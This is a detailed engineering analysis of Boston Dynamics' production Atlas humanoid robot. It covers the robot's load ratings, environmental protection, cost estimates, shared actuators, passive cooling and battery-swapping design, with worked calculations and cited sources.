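The sheet gives three weight capacities: 50 kg (110 lb) "instant", 30 kg (66 lb) "sustained" and 20 kg (44 lb) "one-handed". The launch announcement and many press reports mention only the 50 kg figure, which Hyundai Motor Group calls the "maximum payload capacity". The 30 kg figure is more useful for factory planning. The US safety institute NIOSH uses 23 kg as its starting limit for a person lifting under ideal conditions, so a robot that could lift 30 kg all day would handle some loads that currently need two people or a hoist.

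Boston Dynamics does not define "instant" or "sustained". "Instant" could mean one second or thirty, and "sustained" could mean holding a load without a break or lifting one load after another. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* uses the second meaning of "sustained", saying that the robot can "repeatedly lift" 30 kg. Heat in the motors is a likely reason for having two figures. This heat grows with the square of the torque, so if the load accounted for all of the torque, lifting 50 kg would produce (50 ÷ 30)², or about 2.8, times as much heat as lifting 30 kg. A cool motor can absorb that for a while, but one that has been working for an hour may overheat.

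The distance between the load and the body matters as much as the duration. A 30 kg part held 0.6 m in front of the shoulders produces 30 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 176 newton-metres of torque, or 88 at each shoulder, excluding the weight of the arms. At 0.3 m, the torque at each shoulder is 44 newton-metres. Boston Dynamics does not give a distance for any of its load capacities, so the robot might be able to carry 30 kg against its chest but not place the same part at the back of a deep rack.

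The load also affects balance, because to stand still the robot has to keep the combined centre of mass of its body and the load above its feet. If it held a 50 kg part 45 cm in front of its ankles, it would have to shift the centre of its own 90 kg body back by 50 × 45 ÷ 90 = 25 cm to keep the combined centre of mass directly over the ankles. With a 30 kg part, the shift would be 15 cm. Its feet extend in front of the ankles, so it can lean back somewhat less than this, but a heavy load still leaves less margin if someone bumps into the robot or the part slips.

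The one-handed figure of 20 kg is harder to interpret because it falls between the loads each arm carries in a two-handed lift, about 15 kg of a 30 kg load and 25 kg of a 50 kg load. If one arm can sustain 20 kg, two should be able to sustain 40 kg, so something other than the arms, such as the back, legs or battery, must set the sustained limit of 30 kg. Otherwise, 20 kg is a brief maximum for one arm, and its sustained limit is lower.

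The hydraulic Atlas handled car parts weighing up to 11.3 kg in its last months. This was a demonstration load, not the robot's limit, so it does not prove that the new robot is nearly three times as strong.

### Dust, water and temperature

Boston Dynamics rates the product version IP67. The code comes from IEC 60529, an international standard for how well a casing keeps things out. iTeh Standards' *Degrees of protection provided by enclosures (IP Code)* explains that the first digit covers access to dangerous parts and the entry of solid objects, and the second covers water.

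A first digit of 6 is the highest level and means that no dust gets in. Bopla's *Protection Classification IP 67 to DIN EN 60529 (VDE 0470)* describes the test. The tester puts the equipment in a chamber full of suspended talcum powder while a vacuum pump lowers the pressure inside the casing, which draws powder in through any gap. The equipment passes if no dust is visible inside afterwards. Dust protection matters in a car plant because conductive metal dust from grinding can cause short circuits, and grit wears down gears.

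A second digit of 7 means protection against temporary immersion in water, usually described as 30 minutes at a depth of 1 m. That depth applies to equipment less than 85 cm high and is measured to its lowest point. For taller equipment, the standard requires the top to be 15 cm below the surface. If a laboratory tested a complete Atlas standing up, the robot's feet would be just over 2 m down, where the water pressure is twice that at 1 m.

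The rating's immersion test uses still, fresh water, so passing it does not show that the robot can withstand a pressure washer. That requires a separate test, and equipment that passes both can carry both codes, such as IP66/IP67. The immersion test does not cover oils, coolants or cleaning chemicals. It is also normally done on new equipment, but seals around turning joints wear with use. Boston Dynamics does not name a testing laboratory or state whether the rating applies to the whole robot, including the hands and the replaceable battery. Its launch announcement uses the looser phrase "extremely water-resistant".

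Hydraulic cylinders had a natural advantage over electric motors in dirt and water. Properly sealing an electric robot removes much of that advantage, but it also prevents the robot from cooling its motors by drawing in outside air.

The operating range is −20 to 40 °C (−4 to 104 °F). The lower limit covers unheated loading areas in winter and some frozen-food warehouses. In the cold, a battery delivers less energy and the grease in the gears thickens. Near the upper limit, the motors have more trouble shedding heat. Suppose a motor's coils can safely reach 120 °C. They can be 100 degrees hotter than their surroundings in a 20 °C room but only 80 degrees hotter at 40 °C, so they can shed about 20% less heat. Because the heat a motor produces rises with the square of its torque, the torque it can sustain falls by about 11%. If Boston Dynamics measured the 30 kg capacity in a cool laboratory,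 the robot might sustain closer to 27 kg in a hot building. The sheet does not state whether all the listed figures apply over the whole temperature range.

### The three robots compared

The figures for the prototype's height and weight come from CBS's broadcast, and eWeek and The American Bazaar repeated them. Boston Dynamics engineers and outside researchers put the last hydraulic robot's weight between 75 and 82 kg, but *Atlas*, an article by Kristina L. (2023) on the Los Angeles Times' site for high-school writers, gives 196 pounds (89 kg). That article is also the source of the top speed below, 8.2 feet per second, and is weaker evidence than the engineers' statements. The robot may have gained weight as the company modified it.

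| | Last hydraulic Atlas, 2016–2024 | Electric prototype, from 2024 | Product version, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.5 m (first announced as 1.75 m) | 1.75 m | 1.9 m |
| Weight | 75–89 kg, depending on the source | About 91 kg | 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 28 | Unknown | 56 |
| Continuous rotation | Unknown; range of motion limited overall | Several joints, including hips, wrists and neck | Yes, but joints not specified |
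| Reach | Unknown | Unknown | 2.3 m, method of measurement not given |
| Load | Handled parts of up to 11.3 kg; limit unknown | Unknown | 50 kg instant, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg one-handed |
| Running time | 30–60 minutes | Unknown | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Top speed | 2.5 m/s, from a weak source | Unknown | Not on the sheet |
| Dust and water rating | Unknown | Unknown | IP67 |
| Operating temperature | Unknown | Unknown | −20 to 40 °C |
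| Price | Not for sale | Not for sale | Not on the sheet |

The prototype did the factory test and the CES demonstrations, but its column has the most gaps, so it is hard to judge how far its results apply to the product version. The two robots weigh nearly the same, but the prototype's lifting capacity and running time are unknown.

### What the sheet leaves out

The specification sheet leaves some terms undefined. It also omits the robot's walking speed, joint torque, battery energy capacity, onboard computer, price, noise level, accuracy in positioning parts and expected service life.

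Walking speed would help a factory estimate how much work the robot can do. Humanoid.Guide lists a maximum of 8 km/h (2.2 metres per second), but neither the specification sheet nor the product page includes this figure. Even if it is correct, the robot would probably walk much more slowly when carrying a heavy part near people.

Joint torque figures would show how much the robot can lift at different distances from its body, which the three weight capacities do not. Accuracy matters more as the work becomes harder. The robot may be able to slide a roof moulding into a wide slot with an error of several millimetres, but fitting a part to a car can require much greater precision. According to Crowe, Hyundai wants Atlas to do complex assembly by 2030.

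The Decoder reports that the robot uses Nvidia chips but does not name a model. TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026) mentions Nvidia only in connection with training, which can take place on computers outside the robot. The onboard computer's power affects how large a neural network the robot can run by itself. To use a larger network, the robot has to send data to another computer and wait for the answer, which makes it dependent on the factory's wireless connection.

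According to the specification sheet, the robot can work autonomously, be controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset, or be steered with a tablet. The sheet does not state how much of a normal shift the robot can work without help. Boston Dynamics uses the phrase "minimal supervision", which could mean one person watching two robots or twenty, a large difference in labour cost for a buyer.

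### Where the circulating prices come from

Boston Dynamics announced no price at the launch, as TechRadar noted. Some of the figures in circulation are guesses at what a customer would pay, and others are estimates of what the robot costs to make.

The most common guess, about $150,000, is double the price of Spot. When the prototype appeared in 2024, Asia Business Daily's *'Listing Homework' Boston Dynamics... Unveils New Electric Robot* reasoned that since Spot cost more than 100 million won, Atlas would easily exceed 200 million won, or about $148,000 at the article's exchange rate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai's Georgia plant to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot from October* (2025) used Spot's starting price of $74,500 to estimate "around $150,000 or more", but noted that the price was not final. In January 2026, TechRadar guessed that Atlas would cost at least twice as much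 as Spot and perhaps three times as much, which would be $150,000 to $225,000. All three publications based their estimates on Spot's price, and none had information about the price of Atlas. Spot is also a poor guide to the cost of Atlas, because it is a four-legged inspection robot and Atlas is a much larger machine with two hands.

A higher figure, $300,000, refers to manufacturing cost. Notebookcheck's *Replacing workers with Atlas humanoid robots may not be feasible*, published three weeks after the launch, says that the robot "reportedly" costs this much to make and that cheaper actuators could reduce the cost to $130,000 by 2030. It names no source for either number. The blog Live in the Future attributes the $300,000 to analysts but cites Notebookcheck for it, so it adds no independent support.

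The same blog reports that Hyundai wants to price Atlas below $320,000, a figure it traces to Korea JoongAng Daily. It describes this as the approximate cost of employing two American factory workers for two years, at $80,000 per worker per year. That makes it an upper limit for a future price, and the robot could sell for much less.

In mid-2026, Asia Business Daily gave lower figures in its coverage of an investor event that Hyundai held in Boston in May. It put the production cost at $140,000 per robot at the start of mass production, falling to $30,000 once production exceeds 50,000 units. The article does not attribute these figures to a speaker, but the context suggests that they came from the company. Hyundai plans to use more than 25,000 robots in its group's factories, so reaching 50,000 would require either many outside customers or a much larger programme at Hyundai and Kia. The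 article does not specify whether 50,000 is an annual figure or a running total. The planned capacity of 30,000 robots a year is too low to produce 50,000 in one year, but would reach that total in under two years.

In June, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that the parts for one Atlas cost about $74,850, according to Shin (2026), *'100 Million' Possible Once Atlas Mass Production Begins in Earnest*. From this it predicted an initial selling price of around $120,000 and an eventual price of around $70,000. The eventual price is below the estimated current cost of the parts, so it depends on the parts becoming cheaper. The initial price is $20,000 below the production cost reported from the investor event. If both figures are right, Boston Dynamics would lose money on each of the first robots it sold.

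## The actuators, interchangeable limbs and cooling

Actuators are the most expensive parts of a humanoid robot. In January 2026, Hyundai Mobis (2026), the car-parts maker that will supply them for Atlas, put them at more than 60% of a humanoid's material cost. In October, *Atlas, Headed for a US Factory in 2028* (Ham, 2026) gave an estimate of 40 to 60%. On the product version, the actuators also determined the limbs' shape, how technicians repair them and how the robot sheds heat.

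In a March 2026 Boston Dynamics webinar, three people who worked on the design credited the actuators with making the robot possible. They were Chris Thorne, who leads the Atlas hardware team; Yabroff, the head of industrial design; and James Kuzio, who leads the computing and sensing team.

### Why one actuator can serve at both hip and ankle

Engineers often designed a different actuator for each location on the company's older robots, to suit the space and loads there. The production Atlas can use the same actuator in the hip and the ankle.

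An ankle can need nearly as much torque as a hip. If the 90 kg robot stands on one leg and leans until its centre of mass is 15 cm in front of the ankle, that ankle has to produce 90 × 9.8 × 0.15 ≈ 132 newton-metres. If it stands on both legs and bends over to hold a 30 kg part 60 cm in front of its hips, with 45 kg of its own weight centred 30 cm in front of them, the part adds 176 newton-metres and the upper body 132. Each hip then has to produce about 154. The distances and the 45 kg are assumptions.

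Weight is the harder problem. A part's resistance to swinging grows with the square of its distance from the pivot, so an actuator 0.9 m below the hip adds 81 times as much resistance as the same actuator 0.1 m below it. Designers therefore try to keep ankles light. An ankle actuator that is slightly too big makes the robot use more energy at every step.

Using the same actuator in the hip and ankle adds less weight if the actuator produces more torque per kilogram. Suppose a hip needs a peak torque of 300 newton-metres and an ankle needs 200. At 40 newton-metres per kilogram, the hip actuator weighs 7.5 kg and a purpose-built ankle actuator weighs 5 kg, so using the hip actuator in both places adds 2.5 kg to each ankle. At 120 newton-metres per kilogram, the two would weigh 2.5 kg and 1.7 kg, and the extra weight would be only 0.8 kg. An engineer might well accept that to avoid designing,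 testing and stocking a second type of actuator.

The webinar team said that Boston Dynamics invested heavily in actuators early on and that the result has "something like 2 to 5 times more performance than anything we could buy". They said the number depends on the metric, but not whether they meant torque per kilogram, power per kilogram, torque for a given size, efficiency or something else. They also did not name the products they had compared it with. The claim plausibly explains why the company makes its own actuators, but nobody outside the company can check it.

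The Robot Report noted in 2025, during the prototype's development, that Boston Dynamics was building its own actuators, as were its competitors Apptronik and Figure.

Boston Dynamics' acrobatic videos offer some indirect evidence of the actuators' strength. Aya Durbin, now director of product for Atlas, argued in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas* (2026) that a backflip is worth showing partly because it demonstrates how strong the actuators are. A backflip takes about a second, so it tests peak power, while a shift of lifting car parts depends much more on how well the motors handle heat.

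### Two types, and a count of 23

The product version has two main types of actuator. *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?*, a blog post that draws on posts by Atlas product lead Mario Bollini, describes the robot as having "only two unique actuators". The webinar team spoke of stocking two types of motor that together could be used to repair any joint in a limb.

A team member also mentioned in passing building a robot with "10 of 1 actuator and what 13 of another", a total of 23. The wording suggests the speaker was recalling the figures from memory.

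If each of these actuators drives one degree of freedom, 33 of the robot's 56 are unaccounted for. Most of these are probably in the hands, because an actuator big enough for a hip would not fit in a finger. "Only two" therefore probably describes the body and excludes the small motors in the hands. There may be fewer than 33 of these motors, since one motor can bend several finger joints through a linkage or tendon.

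The hands may not account for all 33. The hydraulic contest robot had six joints per leg and seven per arm. A humanoid with the same joints would need 26 actuators for its limbs alone, three more than the team's total. The product version must therefore have fewer limb joints or use smaller actuators for some of them, perhaps at the wrists.

Because the left and right limbs are identical, together they must contain an even number of each type of actuator. Thirteen is odd, so if the count is right, at least one actuator of that type is on the robot's midline, in the waist or the neck. The team debated whether the robot needed to nod, since this requires a separate actuator in the neck. They kept it mainly because tilting the head helps the robot see its feet and high shelves.

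The count may also explain why Asia Business Daily reported only about 10 actuators per robot. Hyundai's planned factory would make 350,000 actuators a year, but building 30,000 robots a year with 23 actuators each would take 690,000. If the factory made only the type of which each robot has 10, the robots would need 300,000 a year, leaving 50,000 for spares and other uses. This is a guess, but it fits both reported numbers.

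Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behavior, explained why Atlas has legs in a 2026 interview with John Koetsier. A wheeled base that can move in any direction usually has four wheels, each with one actuator to drive it and another to steer it. Rodriguez said this total of eight is almost the same as two legs need. Wheels would also require a wider base to keep the robot stable when it reaches out with a heavy part.

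### The same limb on either side

The team said the robot's left and right legs are identical parts, and so are its left and right arms. Human legs are not interchangeable in this way because the left is a mirror image of the right.

Atlas's limbs avoid the problem because they have no front or back. If the left leg is turned half a turn about its long axis and fitted on the right, its outer side still faces outward, but the side that faced forward now faces backward. A human knee would then bend the wrong way. Atlas's leg can bend in either direction, as *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?* points out, so it works equally well on either side.

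This symmetry halves the number of different limbs that a factory has to stock, from four to two. It also makes the spares more useful. Suppose a factory keeps two spare arms, and arms fail on two robots before a delivery arrives. Identical spares could repair both robots. One left and one right spare would leave a robot out of service if both failures were on the same side, which would happen half the time if left and right arms fail equally often.

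Boston Dynamics told Crowe that a technician can replace any limb in the field in under five minutes. The technician can then open the removed limb at a workbench, replace the faulty actuator with one of the two stocked types and store the limb as a spare.

Fast repair would be valuable even if each actuator were quite reliable. If each of the 23 had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance of all of them surviving the month would be 0.99²³, or about 79%, so roughly one robot in five would have a failure. In a fleet of 100 robots, one would break down on most working days. Five-minute repairs would barely disrupt the factory, but if each repair took two days because a specialist had to travel, the fleet would lose about 1,000 robot-hours a month.

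Only the manufacturer could repair the hydraulic contest robot, which was a weakness. Boston Dynamics now plans to train and certify customers' maintenance staff.

The company has not published a demonstration of the five-minute swap under factory conditions, and the figure may cover only the mechanical exchange. The robot cannot stand unpowered on one leg, so someone first has to lay all 90 kg of it down or hang it up. After the swap, the controller may need to measure the zero position of each new joint, because an error of half a degree at the shoulder shifts a hand 0.7 m from the joint by about 6 mm. Wire-free joints, which the prototype already had, may help by leaving fewer cables to thread through the body, but the new limb still needs power and data from the torso.

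Quick repair also affects how strong each part needs to be. In the webinar, the team noted that extra strength usually adds weight, cost or assembly work. A part that technicians can replace in minutes does not have to survive every accident, so the designers can accept some damage in rare falls to keep the robot lighter. They had not decided how much damage to accept.

Separate limbs also let the company correct wrong guesses. In 2026 the team was choosing hardware for movements that it expected software to control in 2028 and 2030, and it knew that some of those choices would be wrong. It can redesign one part without redoing the whole robot, and keep improving components while the software developers work on the current version. The team expected to use what it learned at partner sites over the next couple of hardware iterations.

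Using the same actuator in many joints probably makes some lightly loaded joints heavier than they need to be, and a design flaw in one actuator type could affect ten or more joints in every robot.

Sharing parts also ties the dimensions of the whole body together. The shoulder looks exactly like the hip, and the upper arm looks much like the upper leg. According to the team, making an actuator slightly bigger increases the robot's height by about four times as much. They did not explain the factor of four, but it probably reflects several actuators stacked between the floor and the head. The team thought this dependence between dimensions was probably the biggest challenge of sharing parts.

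### Fewer parts, and parts that car suppliers can make

Rodriguez told Koetsier that the new robot represents "almost an order of magnitude reduction in complexity" compared with the previous generation. He said it has far fewer parts and far fewer unique ones, is faster and simpler to build, and performs at least as well.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but complexity has no agreed unit, and Rodriguez gave no part counts. A tenfold cut in the total number of parts seems unlikely. The Investor estimates that a humanoid has roughly 5,000 to 10,000 components, so a tenfold cut would leave perhaps 500 to 1,000, or 9 to 18 for each of the 56 degrees of freedom, including gears, bearings, sensors and screws. A tenfold cut in the number of *different* parts is more plausible, because replacing many actuator designs with two eliminates the unique gears, housings and circuit boards of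 each discarded design.

Boston Dynamics also told Crowe that it had limited the number of motors to reduce complexity. That seems hard to reconcile with the robot having twice as many degrees of freedom as the last hydraulic Atlas. The statement would make more sense if the company meant the number of motor types, or the motors in the body without the hands.

According to the webinar team, most of the robot's structure now consists of simple pieces that connect one actuator to the next, so the complicated engineering is concentrated in components that the company builds repeatedly. The team's main argument for this design was reliability. They said the hardest part of engineering a machine is finding every small fault, and the only way to do that is to build many copies.

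Using the same actuator in many joints makes endurance tests more informative. Each robot has 13 copies of one actuator, so ten robots contain 130. If all 130 pass an endurance test, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.3% of such actuators would fail it. If every joint had its own design, ten robots would provide only ten copies of each, and ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The real benefit is smaller than this, because an actuator that survives in the neck might not survive in a hip.

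Costs should fall faster as well. In manufacturing, the cost of a unit often falls by a similar percentage each time the total number built doubles. If that percentage were 15%, building 13 copies of an actuator per robot instead of one would give 3.7 extra doublings for the same number of robots, making each actuator about 45% cheaper. This too is an upper estimate, since a company that made 13 different actuators could still apply some of what it learned from one to the others.

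At the launch, Jackowski said that Boston Dynamics had designed every component "for compatibility with automotive supply chains", but the company did not list the components or their suppliers. The idea is sound, because an electric power-steering unit has a motor, a reduction gear, a torque sensor and a controller, much like a robot joint, and car companies buy such units by the million. The Investor reports an estimate that 60 to 70% of a humanoid's components are similar to car parts, including motors, actuators, sensors and lamps.

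Similar actuators are not necessarily interchangeable, however. A steering unit mostly helps a driver who is also turning the wheel, while a humanoid's knee has to hold the robot up by itself and reverse direction at every step. A car supplier can probably offer its factories, testing methods and purchasing power more readily than an existing part. Even so, the company is in a much better position than it was with hydraulics, when it had to design its own valves.

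### Hyundai Mobis as the supplier

Hyundai Mobis, which belongs to the same group as Boston Dynamics, makes brakes, steering and suspension systems. On 7 January 2026 it announced that it would supply actuators for Atlas, making Boston Dynamics its first customer in robotics. Jackowski said in the announcement that the deal would give Boston Dynamics access to the car industry's "well-established cost structures and scale potential" and speed up actuator development.

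Hyundai Mobis presented the agreement as a sign that Boston Dynamics valued its engineering, reliability testing and mass-production experience. Mobis may have these strengths, but a contract between two companies in the same group is weaker evidence of them than an order from an outside customer. Ham reports that Mobis also wants to sell to other humanoid makers and to develop grippers, sensing modules and controllers.

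The Korean newspaper Electronic Times described the supply chain for mass production in October. Lee (2026) reports in *Atlas's Joints from Hyundai Mobis, Its Heart from Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution* that Mobis had won the entire actuator order. Lee adds that before choosing its suppliers, Hyundai ran development projects with companies that had the necessary technology.

On 30 October, Mobis told investors that it would start making prototype actuators for Atlas in November at its research centre in Uiwang, south of Seoul. It expected to begin supplying actuators in 2028, after testing their performance and reliability with Boston Dynamics. It also planned to roughly double its robotics staff. *Hyundai Mobis Third-Quarter Operating Profit Up 17.2%* (Choi, 2026) reports that the company was using standardised, modular designs to improve the product. *Hyundai Mobis Prepares to Mass-Produce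 Robot Parts* (Moon, 2026) reports that by early December Mobis was preparing for mass production but had not settled how many actuators it would deliver.

On this schedule, Mobis will not make the actuators for robots built in 2026 and 2027, so Boston Dynamics will most likely make them itself. The Investor had reported in January that Mobis would begin supplying them when Atlas entered mass production. It is unclear whether Mobis will copy Boston Dynamics' design or replace it with its own, because the company's phrase "participation in developing" the actuators could mean either.

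If Mobis builds the same design, running the 2026 robots will help find faults in the actuators that factories will rely on in 2028, but if it changes the motor, gears or seals, some of that testing will have to start again. The claimed performance of two to five times that of commercial actuators is also for the existing design, and Mobis would have to match it at a much lower cost.

The price Mobis will charge for its actuators is uncertain. Goldman Sachs estimated that the parts for one Atlas cost about $74,850. If actuators make up 40 to 60% of that, they would cost $30,000 to $45,000 per robot, or about $1,300 to $2,000 for each of 23 actuators. Each would cost less if that 40 to 60% also includes the small motors in the hands.

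Moon estimates revenue of 621 billion won if 5,000 Atlas robots are produced, which suggests a higher price. The revenue appears to be Mobis's. If so, Mobis would earn about 124 million won per robot, or roughly $92,000 at 1,350 won to the dollar, which is more than Goldman's estimate for all the parts together. Some of the revenue may come from cameras, since Lee lists Mobis as a supplier of those too, and parts cost more when a factory makes enough for only 5,000 robots. But the two estimates are too far apart to treat the cost of an Atlas actuator as known.

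### Cooling without fans on the joints

A small, powerful motor produces a lot of heat but has little surface area to shed it. The webinar team said they worked hard to make the actuators efficient but still had "a ton of heat" to manage. They chose passive cooling, in which heat flows from the coils through the metal housing to external fins, and the surrounding air carries it away. The robot's only fan is in its head.

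Fins work by adding surface area. A surface in still air loses roughly 10 watts per square metre, including radiated heat, for every degree it is hotter than the air. Suppose an actuator has to shed 50 watts and its surface can be 40 degrees hotter than the room. It needs 50 ÷ (10 × 40) = 0.125 square metres of surface. The curved side of a smooth cylinder 12 cm across and 12 cm long has only 0.045 square metres, so fins would have to nearly triple that area.

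A fan would remove several times as much heat from the same surface. But the robot would need 23 fans, all of which would have to be powered and repaired, and a joint that depended on its fan could overheat when the fan failed. Fans are also noisy and clog with factory dust. Without them, the company can seal each actuator completely, which makes it easier to meet the robot's IP67 rating for dust and water.

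The team adopted passive cooling partway through the project, when the size of each actuator already affected the size of the whole robot. They recalled late-night discussions about whether the fins could be a couple of millimetres longer and how much taller that would make Atlas. If fins 2 mm longer made an actuator 2 mm larger, the factor of four would make the robot 8 mm taller.

The fins run along the outside of the arms and legs and are part of the robot's appearance. Padding covers some areas, but air can flow behind it. The fins get hot enough that the designers had to leave room around them to protect people's hands.

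To check the design, the team analysed every actuator across all the robot's movements and the full range of factory temperatures. They called this "a ton of analysis work" but gave no measured temperatures. Standing still with a heavy part is probably the hardest case, because the motors must produce torque continuously and the limbs get no cooling from moving through the air. A robot holding a part while it waits for a delayed cart might therefore heat up more than one carrying parts around.

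### Holding a weight at arm's length

The specification sheet gives a one-handed capacity of 20 kg. Holding that weight 0.7 m in front of the shoulder requires a shoulder torque of 20 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 137 newton-metres, not counting the arm itself. A 7 kg arm with its centre of mass halfway along would add 24 newton-metres, for a total of 161. The distance and the arm's weight are assumptions, because Boston Dynamics publishes neither.

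The heat this produces depends on the motor and its gears. Suppose the shoulder actuator produces 15 newton-metres of torque for one watt of heat. To hold the 20 kg weight alone, it needs about 9.1 times that torque. Heat grows with the square of torque, so the actuator produces about 83 watts. The finned actuator in the cooling example could shed only 50 watts, so it would slowly overheat. It could hold the weight indefinitely if the robot brought the weight in to about 54 cm from the shoulder.

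Doubling the gear ratio would also help, because it halves the torque the motor has to produce and so cuts its heat to a quarter, if friction is ignored. But it makes the joint slower and more rigid. The engineers had to find two combinations of motor and gearing that worked acceptably in every joint they would drive, from a hip that supports the robot to an elbow that has to move quickly.

Heat is also a likely reason for the separate "instant" and "sustained" ratings. If the arms weighed nothing, the motors would produce about 2.8 times as much heat holding a 50 kg load as holding a 30 kg load. With 7 kg arms and the load 0.7 m away, the ratio drops to about 2.4, because the motors have to hold up the arms in both cases.

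A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long "instant" might be. It assumes that the motors can hold at most 30 kg indefinitely and that a motor covers 63% of the way to its final temperature in ten minutes, and it ignores the arms' weight. Under these assumptions, a motor that starts at room temperature could hold its share of 50 kg for about four and a half minutes before reaching its limit. If earlier work had already used up 80% of the allowed temperature rise, it could hold that load for about one minute. The coils of a real motor heat up faster than its housing, so the true times could be much shorter. Because the limit depends on what the robot has just been doing, a single duration would not describe it well.

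The same model suggests that Atlas could handle 50 kg parts repeatedly if it had enough time between them. Average heat would stay within the limit if the robot held the load no more than 36% of the time, or about 22 seconds in each minute. Sequencing includes such breaks, since the robot walks back empty-handed after placing each part.

Heat may not be the only limit. Gear teeth can survive an occasional heavy load that would wear them out if it came every minute, and heavy lifting also halves the robot's listed running time. Boston Dynamics has not said which of these factors set the ratings. In June, Durbin slightly clarified the sustained rating, telling the Association for Advancing Automation that the robot can lift 66 pounds (30 kg) "continuously". She said the company was aiming at containers of 50 to 60 pounds (23 to 27 kg), which workers are supposed to move with a lifting aid but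 often lift by hand. Those loads are below the sustained rating, so Atlas should not need its 50 kg capacity for them.

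## Batteries, continuous operation and links to factory systems

Boston Dynamics lists Atlas's battery life as 4 hours, or 2 hours with heavy lifting. Moving heavy containers all day may be within the robot's sustained lifting capacity, but not on one charge. A car plant may run two or three eight-hour shifts a day, so the designers needed a way to restore the robot's power several times a day without losing much working time.

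### Why the robot changes its own batteries

The designers first considered a battery inside the body. In the March 2026 webinar, the Boston Dynamics hardware team recalled asking whether a factory's robots could rely on fast charging. They decided against it because charging a whole fleet quickly would need a lot of power, and because Hyundai eventually wants to use Atlas in general assembly, where workers fit seats, dashboards and other parts to cars on a moving line. The team said there is "really no downtime there".

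LG Energy Solution's *humanoid robots are changing everyday life* (2026) describes a battery cell for humanoids that can charge in about 15 minutes. Atlas's battery reportedly holds about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, and charging it in 15 minutes would take 5.2 kilowatts, before losses. A hundred robots charging at once at that rate would draw 520 kilowatts, compared with about 87 kilowatts if each took 90 minutes.

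Fast charging would not use more energy over a day. If a hundred robots took perfectly spaced turns charging, only about six would be charging at any moment, and together they would draw about 31 kilowatts. But an internal battery can charge only while its robot is idle, and a factory would probably want to charge its robots during the same breaks. A removable battery can charge slowly while the robot goes back to work.

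A much bigger battery would have made Atlas heavier, and the robot would have used more energy carrying it. Running for 24 hours in ordinary use would take about 7.8 kilowatt-hours, or 420 of the cells that Atlas reportedly uses. At a typical 70 grams each, the cells alone would weigh 29 kg, about a third of the robot's present weight.

The team therefore put two batteries on the outside of the robot, within reach of its hands. One powers the robot while it changes the other. Boston Dynamics has not described each step, but presumably the robot walks to the charging station, puts one used battery in an empty slot, fits a charged one and then does the same with the second. The robot has to leave work before both batteries are empty. A three-minute swap at its average power in ordinary use would use only about 1% of 1.3 kilowatt-hours, but the robot also needs enough charge for the walk and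 a possible queue. The electronics must also stop the fresh battery from sending a surge of current into the used one, which has a lower voltage.

The two batteries keep Atlas powered during a swap, but it has to stop work because it leaves its station and needs its hands for the swap. If a line produced one car a minute, three cars would pass during a three-minute swap, so general assembly would still need a relief robot or a person to step in. If each robot were away for five minutes every four hours, including two minutes of walking, one relief robot could in theory cover about 48 others. If the robots instead recharged for 15 minutes, with the same walk, it could cover only about 14.

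Interruptions cause fewer problems in part sequencing, the robot's first job, because a robot can fill carts ahead of time. The battery design therefore matters most for the assembly work that Hyundai plans for later.

### Battery capacity and suppliers

Boston Dynamics does not publish the batteries' energy capacity. ifeng's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Battery Suppliers Confirmed* (2026) gives a figure of 1.3 kilowatt-hours, citing the Korean trade publication The Elec. According to this report, Atlas has 70 cylindrical cells, each 21 mm across, 70 mm tall and rated at 5 amp-hours. At a typical 3.6 or 3.7 volts per cell, that comes to about 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

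It is unclear whether the 70 cells make up one battery or both. If the robot carries only 70 cells in total, it uses about 325 watts on average during ordinary work and 650 watts during heavy lifting. If each battery has 70 cells and the listed running times require both batteries, those figures double.

The smaller total seems more likely, given the charger's specifications. Boston Dynamics lists a 1.5-hour charge time and a 110-volt supply, with 220 volts optional. Adding 1.3 kilowatt-hours in that time takes about 0.87 kilowatts, or 8 amps at 110 volts, before losses. An ordinary 15-amp American circuit can supply about 12 amps for hours at a time. Charging 2.6 kilowatt-hours would take 16 amps, too much for one such circuit, although the station could use two or run on 220 volts.

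In its launch announcement, Boston Dynamics argues that this modest supply saves customers from rewiring or buying expensive electrical cabinets and maximizes the batteries' life. Fast charging at 5.2 kilowatts would draw 47 amps at 110 volts.

In October 2026, Lee named Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution as the battery suppliers. The Elec expects Samsung to supply most of the early batteries. An earlier trade report, *LG Energy Solution’s Batteries Power Atlas Humanoid Robot*, said that LG had supplied the battery pack since the robot's early development and that the pack used the larger 46-series cells. Those cells may belong to an earlier design, or one of the reports may be wrong. iNews24's *After Batteries, Samsung and Hyundai Look to Robots* (2026) says that neither Hyundai nor the battery makers have officially confirmed the suppliers.

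Samsung is also developing solid-state batteries, which replace the usual liquid electrolyte with a solid and can store more energy in the same space. iNews24 reports that the company began sending samples for humanoids to several customers in September and hopes to sell the batteries from the second half of 2027. Samsung thinks they could extend a humanoid's running time to as much as eight hours, but nobody has announced that Atlas will use them.

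### Running for 24 hours

In ordinary use, Atlas runs for 240 minutes between three-minute battery swaps, so it needs about 5.9 swaps a day (1,440 ÷ 243), which take about 18 minutes in total. With heavy lifting, it runs for 120 minutes between swaps and needs about 11.7 a day, which take about 35 minutes. These figures assume that each swap restores the full running time, and they leave out the walk to the charging station.

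| | Ordinary use | Heavy lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Running time between swaps | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Swaps in 24 hours | About 6 | About 12 |
| Total swap time | 18 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Share of the day left for work | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Time between the end of charging and the next swap | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Minimum charging places for ten robots | 4 | 8 |

In both cases, the used set of batteries recharges in 90 minutes, before the robot needs it again, so one spare set per robot is enough. Robots could also share chargers if their swaps were evenly spread through the day. In ordinary use, each robot's batteries occupy a charging place for 90 minutes of every 243, so ten robots would need at least four places.

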